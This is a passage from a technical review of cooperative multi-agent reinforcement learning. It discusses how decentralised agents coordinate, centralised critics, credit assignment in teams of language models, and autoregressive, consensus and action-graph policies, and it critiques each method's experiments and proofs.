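Part of this fall may have a simpler cause, which is that the reward counts the predictions of all four agents. Two replacements that predict badly would lower the team's score by almost half even if the other two did well. In a more informative second experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained two agents from scratch alongside two partners that repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to predict the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.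 The learning method could therefore produce agents that watch their partners, but only when the agents could not succeed by habit alone.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended the question to 37 scenarios, including versions of both StarCraft benchmarks, the small particle tasks that Lowe and colleagues introduced with MADDPG, a cooking game, Hanabi and simulated robots. They trained teams with independent PPO and MAPPO, with and without memory. Memory reliably raised the return in only 43 per cent of scenarios.

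They also measured how strongly two agents' actions depend on each other at the same moment:

I( Aᵢ ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ )

This measure is the mutual information between the two actions, given both agents' current observations. It can be positive even when the agents draw their actions independently. For example, two agents with memory might play the XOR game repeatedly and swap actions at every step. Over many steps, each action determines the other, so the measure is log 2. Yet each agent chooses its action using only its own count of the steps, so the joint policy is still a product given the agents' histories.

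A second measure shows whether one agent's past helps to predict the other's present action. Tessera and colleagues found that coordination often depended on the first kind of link, in which actions match at the same moment, rather than on agents responding to each other over time. They call such coordination brittle. The measures come from teams that trained together, so they point to a likely weakness but do not test it with new partners. Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag experiment is more direct evidence, because reward fell by up to 72 per cent when agents were paired with partners from another training run.

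A centralised critic evaluates the team that is training, so it does not discourage conventions that earn that team a high return. The diagnostic results therefore apply to MAPPO as much as to independent PPO.

### Keeping four components in repair

StarCraft has no known best score, so researchers can compare methods only with each other. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, chose a task small enough for a planning algorithm to find a nearly optimal central policy. They define the *price of decentralisation* as the extra cost of the learned policies relative to that policy:

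(C − C*) / C*

Here C is the expected cost under the learned policies and C* the cost under the central one.

The system has four components, each with its own agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Repairs cost 50, 30, 80 and 90 for the four components, and inspections cost between 3 and 8. Intervening costs a further 4, which rewards agents for intervening at the same time. A system failure costs 750, three times the sum of the repair costs. Each agent acts on its own estimate of its component's condition.

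The researchers varied how many of the four components must work for the system to run. The system has no redundancy if all four must work, and three spares if one is enough. They compared nine learning methods, training each ten times. The table shows the percentage by which the cost of each method's best run exceeded the planner's, calculated from their results.

| Method | How the agents choose | All 4 needed | 3 needed | 2 needed | 1 needed |
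|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | one controller, joint action | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| JAC | one controller, joint action | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| DCMAC | all information, separate choices | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| IACC | own information, centralised critic | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| IAC | own information, local critic | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| MAPPO | own information, centralised critic | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
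| Independent PPO | own information, local critic | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| QMIX | own information, combined values | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| VDN | own information, added values | −0.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 15.4 |

Bhustali and colleagues report that the average excess cost over the planner rises steadily with redundancy, from 0.3 to 10.3 per cent. The averages cover the seven methods from DCMAC down, including one whose agents share all their information. The percentages rise partly because the planner's cost falls, from 747.5 when all four components must work to 50.4 when one is enough. In units of cost, the average excess is 2.0, 6.6, 7.8 and 5.2 from the least to the most redundant system, so it is largest when two components are needed.

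The centralised critic clearly helped the actor-critic methods. With full redundancy, IACC, which uses a centralised critic, cost 6.3 per cent more than the planner's policy, while IAC, which uses local critics, cost 14.9 per cent more. The difference between the two PPO methods was small. MAPPO was slightly better when one component was needed, and independent PPO was better when two were needed. Independent PPO's runs also varied less in the most redundant system.

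#### Why spare components cause trouble

Bhustali and colleagues explain the difficulty with a one-step game. Two components have failed, and each agent can repair its own or do nothing. Repair costs 50 for agent 1 and 30 for agent 2, and the penalty for failure is 240. When one working component is enough, the reward is −240 if neither agent repairs, −50 if only agent 1 does, −30 if only agent 2 does, and −80 if both do.

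Against a partner who repairs half the time, agent 1 averages −65 by repairing and −135 by doing nothing. Agent 2 averages −55 and −145. Both therefore learn to repair, although one repair would be enough. If both components must work, repairing has the higher average by the same margins, 70 and 90, and both agents are then right to repair. The paper proves that a method like VDN, which adds up one value per agent, chooses two repairs in both cases if it trains evenly on all four outcomes.

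Agents with separate policies can correct the mistake, but not always in the best way. Once both repair reliably, either can save money by stopping. If agent 2 stops first, the team pays 50 at every repair instead of the 30 it would pay if agent 1 had stopped. Neither agent can then improve the result alone, because agent 1 would cause a failure by stopping and agent 2 would only add a needless repair by resuming.

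Learning can get stuck in a similar way in the full system. When only one component is needed, the planner's policy maintains the two cheapest components and lets the others fail. The best DCMAC run maintained only component 2. DCMAC's agents share all their information but choose their actions separately, so they can represent the planner's deterministic policy, and their shortfall must come from learning. One run of JAC, the central actor-critic controller, made the same mistake. DCMAC's shortfall of 6.8 per cent is close to the 6.3 and 7.4 per cent of the methods with centralised critics, so most of the shortfall here probably comes from learning rather than from missing information.

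IACC's best team, like some teams in StarCraft, followed a fixed timetable. Its agents for components 1 and 2 each made a repair every five steps, offset from each other by three steps, and never inspected anything. No agent received the time as an input, but without inspections an agent's estimate of the damage worsens by a predictable amount at each step, so the estimate works as a clock.

All the methods with separate agents beat the best simple maintenance rule, which cost 39 per cent more than the planner's policy when the system needed only one working component. The results held for smaller systems and for a lower failure penalty. They do not show how far separate agents fall short of the planner in larger systems, because the planner could solve systems of at most four components. Earlier studies with up to 100 components could compare learned policies only with simple rules.

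### Teams of language models

Researchers now train teams of language models with the same ideas. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) models such a team as a Dec-POMDP in which each agent's action is a whole reply. The environment combines the replies and returns new observations and rewards. Each agent acts on its own history, so the joint policy is the product of the agents' individual policies.

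The joint policy keeps its product form when agents write at the same time, even if their histories contain the same text. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same prompt and each fixes one of two bugs, chosen at random. They pick the same bug half the time, as in the XOR game. Giving each copy different instructions solves the problem, as agent identities did in that game. If the second copy reads the first one's reply before choosing, it can always take the other bug, and the joint policy no longer has the product form.

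Many teams have an *orchestrator*, a model that divides the work and starts other agents. It can assign one bug to one agent and a second bug to another. The agents' actions are independent given their instructions, but correlated when averaged over the orchestrator's choices.

COMA computes an agent's credit by averaging over every action it could have taken, which is difficult when the action is a language model's reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so a critic cannot have one output for each. Researchers have to estimate credit from a few sampled replies or from a model's judgement.

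#### A critic that reads the whole transcript

Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) use a numerical critic in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*. During training, the critic receives the full transcript, the records of tool use and the drafts. When acting, each agent, such as a planner, writer, reviewer or coder, receives only its part of the work, a short shared summary and its own notes. The reward combines quality and speed with penalties for redundant turns and breaking rules.

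Each agent's baseline is what the group would have achieved without that agent's current action, an idea similar to difference rewards. The method section describes this baseline in words, without a formula for estimating it. The actors then use clipped updates, as in PPO.

The tests covered 150 writing tasks and 120 coding problems. The trained team passed 74.6 per cent of unit tests, compared with 61.3 per cent for a single model and 68.1 per cent for a team built with AutoGen, a framework for conversations between models. In writing, it scored 98.7 per cent for structure and style, compared with 94.2 for the AutoGen team and 90.1 for the single model, and worked three times as fast as the single model. The trained team's lead over the AutoGen team in coding is about twice its standard error.

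These gains were measured for the whole system and are not evidence that the centralised critic helped, because the comparison systems were not the same team trained with local critics. On writing tasks, replacing the group baseline with a constant lowered the score from 98.7 to 96.9 and the speed from 3.0 to 2.5 times the single model's. Rewarding agents only for local results lowered them to 94.0 and 2.0. No reported variant kept the shared reward while giving the critic less information.

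#### Credit in words

Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, replace the numbers with text. Each agent's policy is a set of written instructions for a language model, and the agents act in parallel. Training repeats four steps:

1. A critic, also a language model, reads complete episodes and writes how each agent's actions helped or harmed the result.
2. Another model turns each of these comments into a proposed change to that agent's instructions.
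3. A third model merges the proposals from several episodes and resolves conflicts between them.
4. A fourth rewrites the instructions.

Yao and colleagues call the proposed changes language gradients, but the procedure does not calculate a gradient. The proofs about average updates and noise therefore do not apply to it, and neither does the convergence theory for policy gradients.

LangMARL was compared with seven other ways of prompting or revising agents, all using the same underlying model. The table shows its average scores after five rounds of training, next to the best competitor's score on each task. In Pistonball, a row of pistons must work together to push a ball along.

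| Task | LangMARL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions that need several facts (%) | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| MATH, mathematics problems (%) | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 73.2 | 70.1 |
| Overcooked, ring-shaped kitchen | 184.4 | 163.8 |
| Overcooked, kitchen that forces cooperation | 148.9 | 138.5 |
| Pistonball, 10 agents | 37.2 | 33.5 |
| Pistonball, 20 agents | 22.9 | 14.3 |

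LangMARL led on all twelve tasks in the comparison. The lead was one to three points on the language tasks and larger in most of the games, where an agent's own contribution is harder to see. When the Pistonball team doubled, LangMARL's score fell less than its competitors' scores, but still by more than a third. The scores have no error estimates. The language tasks used GPT-3.5-turbo and the games GPT-4o-mini, both far weaker than current models.

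An ablation gives better evidence for separate credit. When the researchers gave all agents the same overall feedback instead of individual comments, scores fell in both Overcooked and Pistonball, and learning became less stable. This tests how the critic divides credit, but it does not compare a critic that reads the whole episode with one that reads a single agent's part.

Yao and colleagues also describe two coding agents that started in the same role, with one ending up writing code and the other reviewing it. This breaks the symmetry between identical agents, but it is a single illustrated example. The researchers say the method's main limit is long tasks, such as software projects with hundreds of steps.

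#### Normalising each agent's rewards separately

Teams trained with numerical rewards usually rescale advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Dr. MAS, a method for training language-model teams covered in Zhang's (2026) survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, does this separately for each agent.

A baseline pooled across agents can undervalue an agent that acts only in harder episodes. Suppose a writer acts in every episode, and a repairer acts only in the half where the first draft fails. The team succeeds, for a reward of 1, in 90 per cent of episodes without a repair and 30 per cent of those with one. Pooling all the agents' records gives an average of (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. The repairer's average reward is 0.3, which is 0.2 below the pooled baseline, because it acts only after a draft has failed.

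The pooled baseline adds noise without changing the repairer's average gradient. The average squared advantage is 0.21 with the repairer's own baseline and 0.25 with the pooled one, about a fifth more. Pooling adds more noise when agents work in episodes of very different difficulty. Normalising each agent separately requires only that agent's own rewards, not a centralised critic.

Of the 84 works kept in Zhang's survey, 23 assign rewards or credit to whole agents and only 2 to single messages. Others assign it to roles, turns or the orchestrator. Only one of the 2 message-level works estimates what would have happened without the message. Zhang selected these works, so the counts don't describe the whole field.

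The largest teams in the survey come from industry. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps. The next version, K2.6, handles 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Learning centres on the orchestrator, which divides the work. The survey found no comparable public account of training for OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, whose documents describe how parallel agents run. It also found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

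## Policies in which one agent's action depends on another's

A centralised critic changes how agents learn, but each agent still draws its action separately, so the joint policy remains a product of the agents' individual policies. Other methods change the policy itself. The most direct is an *autoregressive policy*, in which the agents choose in order and each sees the choices already made. This policy can represent any correlation between the agents' actions. For a team with one shared reward, correlation alone cannot raise the best expected return, so any gain from these methods must come from information that the agents pass on or from easier learning.

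### Choosing in order

Let o stand for the observations of all the agents together. By the definition of conditional probability, any joint policy for two agents equals

π(a₁, a₂ | o) = π(a₁ | o) × π(a₂ | o, a₁)

The first factor is the total probability of a₁, summed over agent 2's actions. The second is the joint probability divided by that total. Repeating the step for each further agent gives the chain rule:

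π(a₁, …, aₙ | o) = π₁(a₁ | o) × π₂(a₂ | o, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The derivation holds for any joint policy, so the form on the right can express every joint policy, whatever the order of the agents. In the XOR game, agent 1 can choose its action by tossing a coin, and agent 2 can take the action that agent 1 did not choose.

The autoregressive form, written as a table, is as large as the joint policy. With four agents and four actions each, both have 255 free probabilities. The saving comes from using a neural network that takes the earlier actions as input and computes four probabilities at a time instead of all 256 together.

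The chain rule conditions each agent's action on all the observations. Fu and colleagues condition it only on the agent's own observation and the earlier actions, so their policies cannot express every joint policy. Suppose agent 1 sees a random bit, agent 2 does not, and the team earns 1 if both actions equal the bit. Separate policies earn at most ½ on average. If agent 1 chooses first, agent 2 can copy it and the team always earns 1, but if agent 2 chooses first, the team again earns at most ½ on average. A shared coin would not help in either order, because the gain comes from the information about the bit that agent 1's action carries.

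### More variety, the same return

In the permutation game, n agents must all choose different actions from a set of n. An optimal autoregressive policy can let each agent choose evenly among the unused actions. Each of the n! solutions then has probability 1/n!, and the entropy of the joint policy is log(n!), or 3.18 for four agents. Independent policies that always succeed have an entropy of 0, because if agent 1 sometimes took action 1 and sometimes action 2, no other agent could take either, which would leave n − 1 agents with n − 2 actions.

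The reward does not favour using more than one solution, but an entropy bonus does. Fu and colleagues set the bonus's weight to 0.05 for autoregressive policies and 0.01 for the others, so the comparison is slightly uneven, though neither weight would make separate policies mix noticeably in the XOR game.

The experiments also included Bridge, where two agents must swap places over a crossing with room for one. Separate policies already reach the best possible return there, so an autoregressive policy cannot improve the return and can only vary who crosses first. When both agents stood at the ends of the bridge, the autoregressive policy had an entropy of 0.74 and separate policies had 0.01, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two options. Under the autoregressive policy, the first agent sometimes entered the bridge and sometimes stepped aside, and the second chose the matching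 action.

Fu and colleagues needed three techniques to get this result. They used an attention network to combine observations with the actions of earlier agents, and shuffled the order of the agents at every step. They also trained the first agent's policy alone, the first two together, and so on, up to the whole team. All these partial policies receive the same return, so in a team of n agents the first agent's part of the gradient counts n times and the last agent's only once. Without training the partial policies, the entropy fell to 0.02. It averaged 0.71 without shuffling and 0.60 without attention, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.03 to 0.28 and 0.44 respectively.

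In StarCraft and simulated football, the autoregressive policies learned tactics that the other policy gradient methods did not. Two marines stood still and took turns to shoot, so that their enemy kept turning between them and never reached either. Three footballers passed the ball between them before scoring, whereas players with separate policies shot from a distance. The football win rates were similar, at 92.7 per cent for the autoregressive team and 90.2 to 90.7 per cent for teams with separate policies.

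In a second test, aimed at higher rewards, Fu and colleagues added the earlier agents' actions to the inputs of HAPPO, a version of PPO that updates the agents' policies one after another. Across six football scenarios, the win rate rose in three and fell in three. The largest change was a fall from 29.2 to 16.7 per cent in a hard counter-attack, where the standard deviation between runs was about 40 percentage points. These results do not establish a difference in either direction.

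Fu and colleagues acknowledge that autoregressive policies trained with their special techniques learn more slowly than separate ones, particularly with many agents. The agents must also choose one at a time, so ten agents take ten turns, and they need a reliable communication channel during execution so that each choice reaches the later agents before they act.

### Learning the best reply to each action

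Letting one agent's action depend on another's can also make a good solution easier to find, even if that solution is a product policy. In the Climb Game, both agents should take action 1, but separate policies move towards action 3.

Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees the choice. Under the initial random policies, agent 1's gradient still favours action 3. But agent 2 has a separate policy for each of agent 1's actions. After one exact update with step size 1, agent 2 responds to action 1 with action 1 in 77 per cent of cases and with the penalised action 2 in less than 1 per cent.

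Action 1 is now worth 8.2 to agent 1, while actions 2 and 3 are worth 4.4 and 4.3. Agent 1 takes action 1 only 3 per cent of the time, but from then on the gradient raises that probability, since the other two actions can never earn more than 7. The agents end up with a policy they could carry out without seeing each other's actions.

Learning from samples is less reliable. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) describes a game in which two agents earn 100 if both choose B and 1 if both choose A. They lose 100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A, and earn nothing in the reverse case. If the agents incur the penalty in an early round, the update makes agent 1 less likely to choose B, and it may stop trying B before agent 2 has learned to follow. Exact updates from a random start would avoid this, because B becomes the better choice for agent 1 once agent 2 responds to it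 with B slightly more than half the time.

### Dependence in training only

Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, use a dependent policy during training but not execution. In their method, MACPF, each agent has an independent policy and a learned correction that takes as input the actions of the agents that chose before it. Adding the correction to the independent policy's action scores gives the dependent policy. The agents follow the dependent policy in training episodes, and both policies learn from the data those episodes produce.

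Wang and colleagues prove that for any dependent joint policy there is an independent one with the same expected return in every state. If the dependent policy chooses (A, A) and (B, B) with probability ½ each, and both earn the same reward, an independent policy can match its return by always choosing (A, A). In a one-step game, the result also holds when the rewards differ, because independent policies can shift gradually from the worst joint action to the best, and their expected reward passes through every value in between, including the dependent policy's.

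The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state. In the example with the random bit, the dependent policy earns 1 and no independent policy earns more than ½. In practice, Wang and colleagues give each agent its own history instead of the state, so the theorem does not cover the partially observable tasks in their experiments.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the independent policy, which learns from behaviour that the dependent policy generated. In the XOR game, a dependent policy that used both solutions would produce the same mixed log, and agents cloned from that log fail half the time. To keep the two policies consistent with each other, MACPF trains them on the same batches and combines the agents' values with the same network.

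In a game with four actions per agent and two equally good solutions, MACPF's dependent and independent policies both reached the highest reward in all five runs. QPLEX did so in three runs, FOP in two and QTRAN in one, while QMIX and MAPPO converged to a lower reward in every run. On four StarCraft maps, the independent policy performed about as well as the dependent one throughout training. MACPF matched or beat the best of four other methods on 16 of 18 maps, and MAPPO, the next most successful, did so on 9.

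MACPF builds on FOP, which rewards entropy and assumes a product policy in both training and execution. Removing the dependent policy from MACPF lowered its results on all four maps tested. Since MACPF's agents share nothing when they act, the dependent policy must help by making learning easier, probably because the agents explore in a coordinated way. In a small test that supports this, two agents steered a point that moved only when both chose the same direction. FOP learned nothing meaningful, while dependent policies reached several of the four goals.

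*Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (Lee, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes earlier methods that apply a similar idea to learning from logged data. They model the team's joint behaviour and then distil the model into separate policies, keeping as much of the coordination as a product of separate policies can represent.

### AgentMixer and what agents cannot see

Distilling a joint policy causes a further problem if the policy uses information that the agents will lack. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents each cross by one of two passages. Each passage has room for two small agents or one big one, and neither agent can see the other's size. A planner that knows both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage together, and otherwise separates them.

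Suppose each agent is big half the time and the planner always sends agent 1 through the short passage. A small agent 2 that imitates the planner takes the short passage half the time, because agent 1 is small half the time. The agents jam when agent 1 is big and a small agent 2 takes the short passage, which happens in one crossing out of eight. They would never jam if agent 2 always took the long passage.

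AgentMixer trains the joint policy and the separate policies at the same time. A network called the policy modifier takes in the state and all the separate policies and produces a joint policy, which generates the training episodes. The modifier must leave each agent's most probable action unchanged. For continuous actions, it keeps each agent's average action and changes only the amount of random noise. If each agent then draws its own noise, the actions are independent given the state, and the only correlation is that the agents explore widely in the same situations.

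Li and colleagues state that the separate policies reach an approximate correlated equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by following a rule that replaces some of its actions with others. The name is misleading here because the policies form a product. In a one-step game, a product policy with this property is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, because an agent's own draw carries no information about the others' actions, so its best rule replaces every action with a single best one. For a team, the guarantee is therefore an approximate person-by-person optimum, such as the pair of actions worth 7 in the Climb Game.

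The table shows the median percentage of battles won after ten million steps on SMACv2, the StarCraft benchmark with random units and starting positions. MAT, the multi-agent transformer, chooses the agents' actions in order and pools all their observations.

| Battle | MAPPO | Autoregressive MAPPO | MAT | AgentMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 51 | 50 | 55 | 68 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 48 | 41 | 63 | 71 |
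| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 48 | 44 | 48 | 66 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 47 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 29 | 20 | 46 | 50 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 38 | 36 | 52 | 52 |

AgentMixer's agents act on local information alone, yet they did at least as well as MAT on every map. The gain must therefore come from easier learning. A version of MAT with decentralised actors did better than AgentMixer in one battle, Protoss with ten units a side, winning 52 per cent of the time.

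The autoregressive version of MAPPO, which follows the design of Fu and colleagues, scored 1 to 9 points below ordinary MAPPO on all six maps, with most of the differences within the spread between runs. Li and colleagues list it among the methods that receive only local information in evaluation, but an autoregressive policy also needs the earlier agents' actions, so it is unclear how well this comparison represents the method.

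The ablation tests more directly for the problem of the two passages. Li and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot whose joints are controlled by several agents. They trained a policy with full information, then trained separate policies to imitate it. The first policy scored very well in training, but the separate policies did badly when they acted on their own observations. The separate policies trained with AgentMixer did much better.

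### A consensus that all agents share

Zhao and colleagues want to avoid choosing in order, since the results of methods like MAT depend on which agent goes first and ten agents have 3.6 million possible orders. Their consensus transformer, CMAT, pools all the agents' observations and computes one vector c, the *consensus*. All agents then choose at the same time, and each takes c into account. The general form is

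π(a₁, …, aₙ | o) = Σ π(c | o) × π₁(a₁ | o, c) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, c)

where the sum runs over the possible values of c. If c were random, it would work like a shared coin. With enough values, it could express every joint policy, because each value could stand for one joint action.

In Zhao and colleagues' version, c is a fixed function of the observations, so the sum has only one term and the joint policy is again a product, given the pooled observations. They argue that the method regains its expressiveness because c changes with the observations. That does not help when the observations stay the same, as in the XOR game. There c would never change, so the team could play either solution but could not switch between them at random, although this would not lower its return.

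With CMAT, the agents have to share all their observations at every step, or one computer has to choose for all of them. Zhao and colleagues say it is meant for tasks such as dispatching taxis, where one operator has all the information. They tested it on nine tasks from StarCraft, simulated robots and football, with five runs each. CMAT did better on most of the tasks than MAT and a later version of MAT that also learns the order in which the agents act.

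These competitors use the same pooled observations and can express more joint policies than CMAT, so CMAT's advantage over them must come from learning. Its advantage over MAPPO could come partly from having more information, because MAPPO's agents act on local observations. Two versions with an extra phase of training did best on all nine tasks. Because of limited hardware, Zhao and colleagues ran every method with fewer parallel simulations than recommended, which they note may have kept some methods from their best results. They leave a randomly sampled consensus to future work and expect that sampling would make training less stable.

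### A graph of possible actions

*Action-Graph Policies* also lets agents act at the same time, after they exchange information. Gupta and colleagues build a graph with one node for every action of every agent. Each node starts with its agent's observation and the action it represents. Two layers of attention then combine information from all the nodes, and each agent averages the results for its own actions into a *coordination context*. It then chooses an action using its observation and this context.

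The context depends on every agent's observation, so the agents must share encoded observations when they act, though not the actions they choose. The contexts contain no random signal, so given all the observations, the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, as in CMAT. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless claim that it can represent a uniform choice of one agent out of N, which is a correlated policy. In their proof, the network computes a shared random number as a deterministic function of its inputs, but the inputs never change in the proof's game, so the output cannot be random. To represent this policy, the agents would need a shared random seed, which the design does not include.

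By the same theorem, any independent policy differs from this uniform choice by a KL divergence of at least log N. But the proof gives −(N − 1) log(1 − 1/N) as the smallest possible divergence. This equals log 2 for two agents, but for three it is 0.81, less than log 3 = 1.10, and it never exceeds 1.

According to the abstract, Action-Graph Policies succeed 80 to 95 per cent of the time on coordination games, where other methods reach 10 to 25 per cent. In the detailed results for a game in which the two of six drones with the fullest batteries must climb, they succeed 95.7 per cent of the time, against 23.2 to 45.0 per cent for the other methods. Drones that use the same rule and know only their own battery level cannot exceed 32.9 per cent, so the gain comes from shared information.

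Deep coordination graphs, at 45.0 per cent, exceed the limit for independent agents given by Gupta and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to random variation and to signals from centralised training. Messages between agents are a more likely cause, since they say the method allows such messages when agents act.

An ablation by Gupta and colleagues fits the same explanation. When they removed the links between different agents' actions, success fell to the level of independent agents. But those links also carried the other agents' observations, so the test does not show whether a graph of actions works better than sharing the six battery levels. A variant that learned by policy gradient instead of Q-learning did about as well as the original, which suggests that the shared context matters more than the learning rule.

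Gupta and colleagues also report that Action-Graph Policies achieve the highest final returns on six small particle tasks, with five runs per method. In one of these, the speaker-listener task, the listener can find out the target without any message if its context contains the speaker's observation. Methods that keep observations private must first learn to communicate, so the comparison would then favour Action-Graph Policies even if their actions were no better coordinated.
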